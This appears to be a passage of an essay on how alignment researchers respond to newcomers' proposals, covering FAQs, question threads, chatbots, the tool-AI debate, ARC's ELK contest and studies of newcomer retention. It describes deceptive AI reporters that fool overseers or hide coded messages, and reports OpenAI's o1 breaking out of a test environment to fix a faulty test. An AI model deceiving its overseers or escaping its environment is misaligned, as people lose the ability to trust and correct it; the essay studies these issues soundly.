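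This supports AISafety.info's warning that shutting down a capable AI might be difficult. It doesn't confirm the entry's stronger claim that a capable enough AI would avoid shutdown, which is nearly true by definition. The entry also says little about the practical problem of shutting down a system spread over many machines. It mentions only in a footnote that some modern language models could arguably count as corrigible, which may be the most important point for a newcomer whose proposal is about today's chatbots.

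### Answers written for everyone

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) partly so that he wouldn't have to think of good answers each time the arguments came up. It is a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, based mostly on conversations with machine learning researchers outside alignment. The Skeptic asks whether smarter models will solve the problem by themselves, whether alignment differs from ordinary AI research, and whether it is too early to work on it.

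On the first question, the Skeptic proposes simply prompting a powerful language model to act as a wise and benevolent adviser. The Advocate replies that a model trained to imitate text will repeat the mistakes of the people who wrote it, even when it could give a correct answer, so developers need to train it further. Smarter models will also be better at seeming helpful when they aren't.

The post's comments are an example of public correction. After a reader suggested a reference on research with current models, the post gained a sentence about it. Another reader suggested a harder question for the Skeptic to ask, which was why anyone should bother with other kinds of alignment research if simple training on human preferences might be enough. That reader sided with the Advocate but admitted having no equally short and convincing answer. A third pointed out that the Advocate's speeches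 were three to six times as long as the Skeptic's. Most of this stayed in the comments, so someone who reads only the dialogue won't see it.

A bingo card of "bad takes" on alignment, shared on Twitter, prompted much shorter answers. One writer objected that such cards never explain what is wrong with the arguments they mock, and replied to all 24 squares. Many of the replies are helpful, but some are just dismissals in FAQ format. For example, the full reply to the idea of training several AIs and letting them fight it out is that this doesn't seem to solve the alignment problem or remove the need for a solution.

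The writer had presented the replies as conversation-starters, and readers argued with them. One said that the answer to "just merge with the AIs" misread the idea by comparing a merged AI to a virus inside the body, when supporters mean a fast connection between brain and computer. Another warned that a tweet-length reply gives little evidence for a claim that takes a book to defend.

MIRI published a set of questions and answers online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Shortly before the book came out, MIRI expected them to total 150,000 to 300,000 words. *Resources for Introduction* advises readers to look up particular questions instead of reading everything, and to submit any that are missing. Newcomers with a proposal should probably start with *Resources for Chapter 11*, which covers a "grab bag" of alignment ideas. The answers are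 meant to support the book's argument, so readers may want to check elsewhere whether other researchers agree.

The interactive guide *AI Safety Arguments* is meant to give readers answers that better fit their objections. Each chapter opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who don't can choose from several objections, most taken from interviews with AI researchers, and read a reply. This is a sensible design, though it can't help someone whose objection isn't listed.

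### AISafety.info and the cost of a good answer

AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, is an attempt to put all of this in one place. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started it. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023) reported that the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. Every answer has an edit button that leads to a working document where anyone can comment.

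The launch drew useful criticism. One reader asked what AI systems were capable of when the introduction called them "increasingly capable", and thought such gaps would lose anyone who didn't already know about AI. The team agreed to consider adding text and links, but pointed out that fuller explanations would make the introduction longer.

Writing good FAQ answers costs money. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. AISafety.info reported about $100,000 in grants for such fellowships in its 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. That is roughly $360 for each of the 280 published answers, not counting unpublished drafts or volunteers' time. If a researcher's hour is worth $60, an answer pays for itself once it replaces a dozen half-hour replies.

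The site probably has enough readers for that. A team member reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, before the soft launch. But nobody knows how many of those visitors would otherwise have asked a researcher. The application also admitted that the project could do harm if views common in AI safety turned out to be wrong. A mistake in a popular FAQ can mislead thousands of people before anybody corrects it, rather than just the one person who reads a private reply.

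Somebody also has to keep the answers up to date. AISafety.info's team wrote in an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, that the project was about to die. It was spending $6,000 a month, half its usual amount, and had raised $395 towards a goal of $40,000. The site survived until at least February 2026, since Alignment Research Feed, which lists new publications, includes an answer from that month.

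### The question threads

Some newcomers would rather ask a person but are afraid to. Two days after Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* appeared, Aryeh Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (2022) on LessWrong. Englander had questions about *AGI Ruin* but didn't want to look uninformed or risk being yelled at, and didn't have time to do the research that seemed to be expected first.

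The thread removed those barriers by letting people ask questions without doing background reading or searching for an answer first. They could also ask on behalf of someone else, so no one could tell whose "dumb" question it was. Englander particularly welcomed questions of the form "but why can't we just do ABC?", which is how many naive proposals begin.

The rules required answerers to assume good faith, not to insult people or berate them for skipping the research, and to think very carefully before downvoting a question, even one that looked like trolling. Englander preferred a short answer with a link to a longer one, followed by a direct answer alone, a bare link, and lastly silence. A short answer with a link deals with most of the failures described above, because anyone who summarises the objection has to think about whether it fits.

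One of the first questions was why researchers assume that an AGI would maximise a single measure of success, when people and organisations don't. People gave several different answers and argued about them at length. One person said that all existing machine learning systems were maximisers, and another doubted that this was a helpful way to think about a trained model. A volunteer then added a reworded version of the question to Stampy. An FAQ entry with a single answer would have hidden the disagreement.

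The threads became roughly monthly for a while, under different hosts. LessWrong records these comment counts:

| Thread | Comments |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 526 |
| July 2022 | 132 |
| September 2022 | 48 |
| November 2022 | 106 |
| January 2023 | 82 |
| April 2023 | 89 |
| May 2023 | 44 |
| July 2023 | 41 |

The list, last edited in December 2024, has no later thread, so the series has probably ended. The counts include replies and don't measure how many newcomers took part. The first thread may have been unusual because it followed an alarming post. Later, people could also ask a chatbot basic questions in private, but there is no evidence that this caused the threads to dwindle.

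The rules also changed in later threads, where answerers were encouraged to link to the relevant Stampy answer as a great way to help with minimal effort. That made sense for a project trying to build an FAQ, but it removed some of what had made the first thread attractive.

### Chatbots that supply the objections

In 2022 a LessWrong post suggested an AI tool that would respond to an alignment proposal with common criticisms of it. In one sample exchange, a person who studies bias in training data describes their work. The tool replies, without explaining why, that fairer AI is good for products but doesn't reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). A tool that learned from such examples would mainly produce short dismissals faster.

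The following March, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* (2023) offered $5,000 for a chatbot that would search alignment writing and answer newcomers "with infinite patience". Several people built one within weeks. A commenter still expected a carefully edited FAQ to be much more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot.

AISafety.info now has both. Its page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot searches a selected collection of sources for relevant passages, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links. It can therefore respond to questions that no editor foresaw. It also sometimes makes things up. The site tells readers to check the sources when in doubt, but a newcomer may not know enough to doubt a wrong answer.

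A second chatbot, announced in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), is meant to persuade people that AI is likely to kill everyone. It asks for their best counterargument and then answers it. Its developers considered about a third of its responses "basically perfect". One user tried arguing that the danger was like Russian roulette with five chambers loaded instead of six, which would still be a very good reason to stop, but the chatbot kept trying to convince them that all six were loaded.

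Someone who works on AISafety.info's chatbot explained in the comments why this is hard to fix. Language models don't readily show curiosity about what a person believes. Efforts to make them more curious tend to make them agree with everything, but guarding against that makes them stick to their initial view. Both faults are serious in a tool for judging proposals. Many newcomers came to overrate their ideas because a chatbot agreed with them too easily, and a chatbot that sticks to its initial view will apply the standard objection whether or not it fits.

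AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* reports that users' ratings of the persuasive chatbot averaged nearly halfway along a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The ratings answer a question about how helpful the chatbot had been, come only from users who chose to respond, and have no comparison group. They also concern belief in the danger, which someone with an alignment proposal usually has already.

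Evidence about the written material is no better. In a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), 28 machine learning researchers rated introductory readings and preferred the more technical, less philosophical ones aimed at their own field. This helps in choosing what to send a machine learning expert, but the study did not measure what the researchers learned.

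No one appears to have published data on whether newcomers understand the objection after using any of these links, FAQs, threads or chatbots. AISafety.info could test this with little effort by showing some visitors its off-switch entry, then describing a proposal for an AI that needs a new password every morning and asking them what might go wrong.

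## The case for engaging with the proposal

A researcher who engages with a newcomer's proposal has to find where that particular plan would break, whereas someone writing an FAQ entry has to guess what readers will propose. The newcomer sees how to find flaws in a plan and may later be able to do it alone. The researcher may discover that the standard objection doesn't apply. The discussion can also turn an idea too vague to be right or wrong into a question that somebody could spend a few months answering.

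Nobody appears to have tested these benefits in an experiment with alignment newcomers. The best-documented cases are a public argument that began in 2012, a contest in early 2022 and a training programme that summer.

### From a solution to a research topic

Hubinger's comment under Wentworth's post is only a paragraph long, but it is a good model of engagement. He says that proposals for using AI to align AI are research topics in their own right, while admitting that nobody yet knows how to make any of them work. He adds that he would give the same answer to a newcomer who brought him one.

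If newcomers hear that their plan is a research topic, rather than that it fails, they can look for a problem inside it instead of defending it or giving it up. The engineer's AI critic, for instance, needs thousands of plans with known faults to train on, but the plans that matter most are too long for people to check, so it is unclear where the examples would come from. The critic might also overlook the same faults as the planner if both learned from much the same text. The engineer could start studying this with two small models.

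Soares worried about rounding other people's plans down to stupider versions, but an expert who steelmans a proposal can also make the opposite mistake, replacing it with a better one and leaving the newcomer to believe the expert's idea was theirs all along. Asking "Is this what you meant?" guards against both mistakes.

The steelman that Hubinger offered isn't in the comments under the post. Even someone who favours engagement may put off the part that takes time.

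### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend the organisation that later became MIRI. One of his reasons was that it had overlooked a safer way to build AGI.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. In his scheme, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. It might even help researchers design a safe agent.

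He answered some objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could request it, he argued. Anyone who built an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals was ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of safe AI too, so the remedy was to stop people from launching such systems.

This was not a typical naive proposal, because Karnofsky had discussed the subject with the institute's supporters for years and had read the papers they recommended. But they had treated him much as newcomers are often treated. He complained that various supporters had dismissed his objections as "layman's misunderstandings", and that the institute had published nothing that clearly addressed them. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer. He put tool AI in the second group, which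 meant that supporters had been dismissing an outsider because of an argument nobody had properly written down.

Yudkowsky then wrote one, with help from Muehlhauser and another colleague. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that this would make the problem much easier. An AI that solves hard problems of every kind can't consider every possible plan, so the plans it displays will depend on how it searches. The plans may also be too hard for people to check. A chess computer that recommends a pawn move can justify it only with a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might have to trust it because they couldn't check that the resulting protein would fold as predicted.

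Programmers might respond by rewarding the tool when users correctly understand what will happen. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. To prevent this, programmers would need to specify what the patient really wanted, which is much the same problem they face with an agent.

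Yudkowsky also objected to the charge of neglect. Karnofsky had said that the lack of any public discussion of tool AI was one of the things that bothered him most. Yudkowsky asked critics to have some compassion and consider how many "obvious" solutions other people had suggested. Ray Kurzweil proposed merging humans with AIs, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they observe. Several others had called the institute silly for ignoring their solutions. Tool AI also hadn't been the obvious solution to pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

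That is a fair excuse for not having answered Karnofsky in advance, but it doesn't excuse the supporters who told him he had misunderstood. They could have said that nobody had worked through his idea yet.

One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky missed the point. Karnofsky had asked the institute to investigate a wide range of possible tools, and Yudkowsky had shown only that a few extremely powerful ones might be dangerous. The commenter said that Google Maps doesn't model its user at all, and that the reply didn't explain how it could do harm. The commenter added that few AI researchers had thought of the institute's own approach either, so the unpopularity of tool AI was no reason to ignore it. Another reader answered that the argument was about AGI, so the real Google Maps was irrelevant.

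The second reader was right about Karnofsky's boldest claim, that a tool AGI could make earlier work on safe agents unnecessary. A tool that useful would have to be very powerful. But Karnofsky's critics could have granted that weaker tools deserved separate consideration, and the reply said little about them.

The argument continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to restate his proposal using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning machine. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI only predicts its own future inputs. Its users would not know how the programs inside it represented the world, so they couldn't simply ask it to display the consequences of an action. Karnofsky answered that good interfaces solve similar problems in ordinary software, but Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison. They were now disagreeing about whether people could read what a capable system knows, which is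 a more useful question than whether Karnofsky was a confused layman.

### Who was right about tools?

Karnofsky did change his mind, though he doesn't give Yudkowsky's reply much of the credit. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled assuming that AI experts had good unstated reasons for ignoring the risk, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one of them. As he got to know the field, he concluded that the experts had no such reasons.

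*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky's longer account for Open Philanthropy, adds a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, seemed like it might make agents easier to build than tools. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also produced systems whose inner workings were very hard to see. Karnofsky had known in 2012 that both developments were possible but had thought them unlikely. He felt that new observations had changed his mind, rather than the discovery of any particular logical mistake.

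This is one person's memory of his own reasoning, but it is a reason to expect less from a careful reply. If thousands of words from a leading researcher didn't persuade an unusually patient critic, a reply that takes half an hour to write may not persuade a stranger. The exchange may still have helped Karnofsky see which facts his proposal depended on, and so how to interpret the new evidence when it came.

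Yudkowsky had low expectations too. He wrote that when he showed would-be AI designers how a design would go wrong, they usually said that of course they hadn't meant that. He preferred to explain the flaw to a neutral judge. Engaging in public reaches many neutral judges, because other people with the same idea can read the exchange without having to defend anything they have said.

For a few years after chatbots became popular, Karnofsky's prediction that AGI would be a tool by default looked quite good. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked how each side had done. One commenter on LessWrong credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought the writer Gwern was winning because people were already turning language models into agents as fast as they could. Gwern had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would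 be less intelligent and valuable than agents. Another commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become very general without acting much like an agent. A third expected agents by default, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete in five years.

It took less than five years for the leading AI systems to start carrying out long tasks as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, one of MIRI's online answers for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this partly to companies trying to supply the agents that customers want. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test.

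Karnofsky's forecast was therefore wrong, but the success of agents doesn't show that tools would have been less safe. Some of the arguments against him also look weaker now. Yudkowsky had stressed the gap between an instruction that sounds harmless in English and a program that carries it out harmlessly. MIRI later illustrated a similar point with a magic broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Another respondent to West observed that a robot running on a language model would probably use common sense and just fill the cauldron, but allowed that an AI might still deceive people or seek power. A researcher who links to the 2012 reply today should say which parts still hold.

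### The builder and the breaker

Ten years after the 2012 exchange, the question of whether people can read what a capable system knows came up again, this time with prize money offered for work on it. There is no sign that the later work came from that exchange. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem ELK after its own title, which means getting a model to report what it knows.

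Suppose an AI guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible action, and people approve the actions that lead to good footage. But some actions might let a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, so that the footage looks fine after the diamond is stolen. The predictor's internal state may still contain the information that the diamond will be gone, so the AI's developers train a second part, the reporter, to use that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

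People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. An honest reporter, which the researchers call a direct translator, does well in training by saying what the predictor knows. A human simulator does just as well by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only in the cases where the truth matters most, when the footage would fool a person.

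The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where two of the three authors worked, tackles this with a two-player game. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter, but doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. The builder then has to change the method or explain why the situation couldn't arise.

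One proposal in the contest was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the footage stays the same. A human simulator bases its answers on the footage, so it should give the same answer every time and lose the reward. In the Alignment Research Center's account of the results, the breaker responds with a human simulator that makes things up. It uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose one of the many stories that fit the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but don't reveal whether the diamond is gone.

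The builder can try again by rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI, perhaps one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. The breaker replies that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. The builder can then allow only short answers and check them for consistency. The breaker now has to work harder to find a counterexample, and suggests that the reporter could hide its code in answers about things the footage doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

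ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently. It gave prizes to proposals that the breaker needed an extra assumption to defeat, and only honorable mentions to those that a code in the wording could defeat.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* is a good example of how to treat newcomers' proposals. It listed nine features of the hardest cases, so entrants knew the standard objections before they started. They could win by handling all the existing counterexamples, even if a new one could then defeat their proposal. The organisers also invited questions, however "dumb", and promised to try to answer them all.

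ARC's method is open to moridinamael's complaint that researchers reject ideas for not being guaranteed to work, since a single far-fetched counterexample can defeat a proposal. One commenter thought demanding a solution for every possible model was a mistake that ruled out the most promising approaches. ARC acknowledged that its worst cases might never come up in practice. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence against a proposal than an objection based on something likely to happen.

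### What the prizes bought

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals:

| Result | Proposals | Share of proposals | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of $5,000 to $20,000 | 32 | 16% | $250,000 |
| Honorable mention of $1,000 | 24 | 12% | $24,000 |
| No award | 141 | 72% | $0 |
| All | 197 | 100% | $274,000 |

That is about $1,400 per proposal received and $4,900 per proposal rewarded, not counting the judges' time. By comparison, AISafety.info's grants came to roughly $360 per published answer.

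The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the contest entries, and reported that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches its researchers had already considered, and the proposals were more similar to each other than the researchers had expected. This fits Wentworth's impression that newcomers' ideas are highly correlated, though the contest posed one narrow problem and gave everyone the same examples to start from. ARC had offered $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either promising enough or hard enough to break. Nobody won more than $20,000, so ARC apparently found nothing that fully met those criteria.

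ELK remained unsolved. Mark Xu, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed any fundamental obstacle. Xu guessed there was "maybe 1/3rd chance" of solving the whole problem.

The contest was therefore an expensive way to buy new solutions. But ARC had said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The awards are some evidence that the contest did this, because an entrant could hardly get past the existing counterexamples without understanding them. Nobody has reported how many entrants went on to do alignment research.

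ARC also sorted most of the proposals into nine main strategies and seven smaller groups and published a response to each, which later newcomers can read. Some of these strategies began as vague ideas and became much more precise as contest entries. For example, machine learning researchers often hope that an AI trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest, since each later change is small. In the contest, this became a plan to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. The breaker answered that a predictor might at some point start to understand the world in a completely new way. To stay honest, the reporter would then have to learn a new translation all at once, and simulating a human might be easier. Researchers can study whether AIs' ways of understanding the world change gradually or in jumps.

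Many entrants suggested using AI assistants or debates to help people judge the answers, an idea close to the engineer's AI critic. ARC replied that its human simulator already represented a person with such help. The engineer would need to explain why simulating a person with a good critic is harder than telling the truth. That reply is demanding, but it gives the engineer a problem to work on next.

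Entrants also built on each other's work. In the comments on Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won a prize for an early idea estimated that they would have been half as likely to think of it without a public comment by Scott Viteri. The winner had suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize money. Viteri later won $10,000 for a separate proposal.

One entrant disputed the objection to their proposal because they thought the judges had rejected it using the counterexample about random answers, which they said didn't apply. A judge replied that it belonged with the proposals for helping another AI, and the entrant argued that the counterexample about hidden codes didn't apply either. The judge then reread the proposal, admitted misremembering and perhaps misunderstanding it, and wrote out an interpretation step by step to show where that version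 would fail. The entrant replied with a more precise version. Although the judges were experts who had set out to read proposals carefully, the discussion reached what the entrant had meant only after the entrant pushed back.

### Learning to attack your own plan

A newcomer who can find the flaws in their own ideas doesn't need an expert to review each one. Wentworth guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and that they can go much faster by looking for problems in their own plans. The methods Wentworth recommends include the builder and breaker game and groups whose members criticise each other's plans. Having a second or third idea in reserve also helps, since people find it easier to criticise a plan when they have something else to move on to.

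Wentworth built much of the 2022 summer training for about a dozen MATS trainees around this. They did an exercise called the Alignment Game Tree, argued about ideas in teams, and could drop a project for a better one, which most did several times. They also spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's, so that they could later consult an imagined critic, or "shoulder advisor". Kross, the newcomer who had taken his ideas to a conference, said that a version of the exercise there and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had turned him away from those ideas.

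Trainees who imagine a critic's objections can also pick up the critic's errors. Wentworth hoped that naming the imagined critic would help trainees separate its opinions from their own, and thought it had worked. In several conversations, a trainee who heard Wentworth disagree replied that their "John model" had already predicted this, which suggests they could anticipate the objection without accepting it.

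Wentworth estimated that the programme saved the median trainee about three years, but called this impression very tentative and subjective. The evidence is weak. The five-year baseline was based on very little data, and the programme had no comparison group, so the trainees might have improved quickly in any full-time summer of research. Wentworth also judged their project ideas at the end of one summer, long before anyone could see whether the projects led anywhere.

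A more serious problem is that Wentworth both designed the training and judged the results. The trainees had spent two days learning what he would object to, so they would naturally produce ideas that he found more mature, whether or not the ideas were better. Wentworth elsewhere suggested measuring progress by how often people change projects because their understanding has changed, but warned that the measure would fail if people started aiming for it. It wouldn't have worked well here, because the programme encouraged people to switch.

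The training could be worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high. Saving three years for each of a dozen people would save 36 years of work, and a tenth of that would still be more than three years, in return for one summer of a researcher's attention and the trainees' own time. Someone who can judge alignment research could test the claim by comparing project ideas from trainees with ideas from applicants who narrowly missed a place, without knowing who took part.

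### Who gets this much attention

Even Wentworth didn't want to spend more time on training than on research. When a reader suggested that improving the programme was now clearly the better use of time, Wentworth disagreed, because a lack of trained people wasn't the only thing holding the field back. Wentworth hoped to hand most of the training over to others. The exercises with imagined critics were so demanding that Wentworth advised most groups not to copy them. The rest of the programme seemed easier to expand, since the trainees did much of the work for each other.

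The people in these cases were also much easier to help than most newcomers. MATS had selected its trainees. The contest's entrants had worked through a long technical report and followed detailed rules, with thousands of dollars on offer. Karnofsky was a professional analyst who had studied the institute for years.

Karnofsky also entered the ELK contest. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), his proposals would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board. He estimated that they took 20 to 30 hours, and said that he had almost no formal technical education. He thought the main benefit was learning what made the problem hard. His account is encouraging, but unlike most newcomers, he had spent years discussing AI with experts, including the head of ARC.

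The senior scientist who could find no opening in alignment suggested that organisers of small alignment workshops reserve a few places for senior people from other fields, starting with those who had already shown an interest. If a guest had nothing useful to add, the workshop would have wasted one place for a few days. The scientist admitted that the suggestion might be self-serving. It would help experienced newcomers far more than students or hobbyists.

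*Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* describes the experience of a more ordinary newcomer, writing under a pseudonym. The writer had worked on exploiting complex technical systems but had no experience in AI safety, and entered the ELK contest to find out whether to change careers. ARC sent short comments on their account of reading the report, but none on their analysis, and didn't answer a follow-up. It had warned entrants that it might run out of time. The writer wasn't angry, but wondered whether the analysis was too poor to be worth criticising, and asked how anyone in that position could find out why. They posted the whole entry on LessWrong, where a reader went through it and explained which parts were hard to follow, without claiming to know whether the idea was any good. The writer replied that they could now see some of their mistakes.

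## Whether newcomers stay

No one appears to have compared how many newcomers stay in alignment after a dismissal, a link or a full reply, whether on LessWrong, on the Effective Altruism Forum or in a training programme. Only a few people have described how a reply, or the fear of one, affected them.

One new LessWrong user said they would rather have a clear rejection than a lot of downvotes. That supports the moderators' view that screening is kinder than publishing a weak post, but it is one person's preference and doesn't show whether rejected users come back. A rejected author asked for reasons they could understand. This is a reasonable complaint about standard reasons, since someone told that a post is "101-level" may not know what the 101 level is.

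Aryeh Englander, who opened the first question thread, felt too intimidated to ask questions in the usual way. A study of replies would miss people who never ask for that reason. Nicholas Kross gave up his first ideas after hearing criticism of them but stayed in alignment. He heard that criticism in person, though, which is very different from reading a one-line reply from a stranger.

All four were still around to describe what had happened, so their accounts can't show how often a dismissal drives people away. Even if nine in ten left, the one who stayed could still comment later that it did no harm.

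LessWrong could produce much better evidence. Some rejected authors get only the standard reasons and others also get a specific message, so staff could compare how many in each group submit something else within three months. Moderators probably send specific messages more often to authors who seem promising, so for a fair comparison they would have to choose at random who gets one. Wikipedia has run experiments of this kind for years, and its public edit history makes it easy to see who stays.

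### After a rejection

On Wikipedia, the closest equivalent to a short dismissal is a revert, in which one editor undoes another's change, usually with less effort than the change took. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 that were not reverted, each by a different editor. It excluded vandalism and self-reverts. After adjustment for experience and type of edit, the reverted editors' odds of still editing eight weeks later were about half those of the others.

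Veterans went back to their usual level of activity within two weeks of having an edit reverted, but people in their first month took more than four weeks to catch up with similar newcomers whose edits had survived.

Editors were also less likely to stay if the person who reverted them had been on the site for a long time. This is the closest match in the data to a put-down from a well-known researcher. It might mean that senior people should be especially gentle, though Halfaker and colleagues point out that veterans may just be better at recognising unhelpful editors and chasing them away.

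The people who stayed got better. Their chance of another revert fell by about 4 percentage points, when the typical chance was 11%. Some of this was caution, because they also made smaller changes. But the researchers also multiplied the number of words an editor added by the number of later revisions those words survived. By that measure, reverts did more good than harm, even after counting the people who quit.

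A defender of short dismissals could fairly cite this result, though an editor can raise that score by learning to write what other editors leave alone. That is useful in an encyclopedia, but an alignment newcomer who learns to propose only what established researchers already accept hasn't necessarily improved.

### Did rejection cause Wikipedia's decline?

Perhaps bad editors are more likely both to be reverted and to leave, without the reverts causing them to leave. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, tried to rule this out by asking experienced Wikipedians to read newcomers' first edits and pick out the people who seemed to be trying to help. Among 1,708 of these newcomers, those reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of editing again two to six months later.

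Newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, but the message may not be why they stayed. It could arrive at any time in the first two months, so people who stayed active for longer had more time to receive one.

Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers with a reverted edit rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover. The researchers concluded that rejection caused at least part of the decline.

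Reverts can't have directly caused much of the fall in retention. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had edits reverted than a year earlier. Even if all 12 left because of it, retention would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points, and it fell by 14. If a revert lowers the odds of staying by 40%, the expected fall is about 1 point. Deleted articles would add something, but most of the rest must have had other causes, perhaps more complicated rules or an unfriendly atmosphere that also put off people whose own edits survived.

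The link between rejection and leaving also appears outside Wikipedia. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the Wikipedia analysis on wikis about games, television and other interests. The study covered 769 wikis, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018). Newcomers with a reverted edit again had about half the odds of staying. The researchers couldn't separate well-meaning newcomers from the others, and they warned against drawing causal conclusions.

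These wikis started in different years but tended to decline at a similar age, so the arrival of Facebook or smartphones doesn't explain the pattern, but age might. Hill's team later studied a wider range of collaborative sites, and the University of Washington (2025) reported that successful ones tend to grow steeply and then gradually get less new content after five to seven years. If most sites go through this, rising rejection could be partly a symptom of aging, because an older site has less easy work left and more rules for a newcomer to break.

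### Rewording the rejection

Many Wikipedians reject edits with software that lets them judge a change and undo it in one click. *The Rise and Decline* found that newcomers often tried to discuss a rejection on the article's talk page. Editors who had reverted by hand in 2010 replied 56% of the time, while those who had used Huggle, a program built for speed, replied 7%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers, those reverted with such tools had about half the odds of staying as those who received an ordinary revert. That sample included vandals, whom the tools exist to catch. Among well-meaning newcomers, the estimated difference was even larger, but so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero.

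The tools also send the newcomer a prewritten message. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) had the software choose at random between three versions of it for about two weeks in 2011. The first, the standard message, was impersonal and told the newcomer to practise on a test page, describe future edits and read an introduction. The second kept these instructions, but the sender gave a username, took responsibility for the revert and invited questions. The third was also personal but left out the instructions.

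This is the only randomized test here of how to word a rejection, and its results for retention are weak. People who got the personal message with instructions were less likely to keep editing over the next 72 hours than people who got the standard one. The personal message without instructions made no clear difference overall, but it did better than the standard one among people who had never received a message before. Of the twelve possible effects on retention that were tested, only these two reached the usual threshold for significance. With twelve independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time.

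According to the abstract, the personal messages were much more successful across a variety of outcomes. Registered users who received the friendly version without instructions were more likely to write to the person who had reverted them. A similar reply to an alignment newcomer might start a conversation that a bare dismissal would have prevented, even if it didn't keep more people in the field.

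The experiment is less reassuring for anyone who relies on form messages because only 2,451 of the 4,512 people who were sent one looked at it within a month, and the analysis covers only them. Many of the others may have already given up, and better wording can't help people who never read the message. The instructions also had little effect, as only 16 of about 2,400 people went on to use the test page. LessWrong's template for introductory AI posts similarly refers rejected authors to background reading, and it would be useful to know how many of them open it.

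All three messages gave much the same reason for the revert, so the experiment tested tone and instructions, not the quality of the explanation. Studies of Reddit come closer to testing that, though none of those described below is randomized. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), users who had received an explanation for a removal, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. Users who say this may not do it, and people who read guidelines are probably more committed to begin with.

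*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), which draws on 32 million Reddit posts, describes how explanations often teach people a community's norms. A more recent analysis followed about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, people broke fewer rules and wrote better posts after moderators removed their posts, and they improved more when they got an explanation. This matches the finding that Wikipedia editors improve after their edits are reverted. It also gives some support to LessWrong's practice of stating a reason, though moderators may give more explanations to people who look capable of learning.

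### Tutorials and home pages

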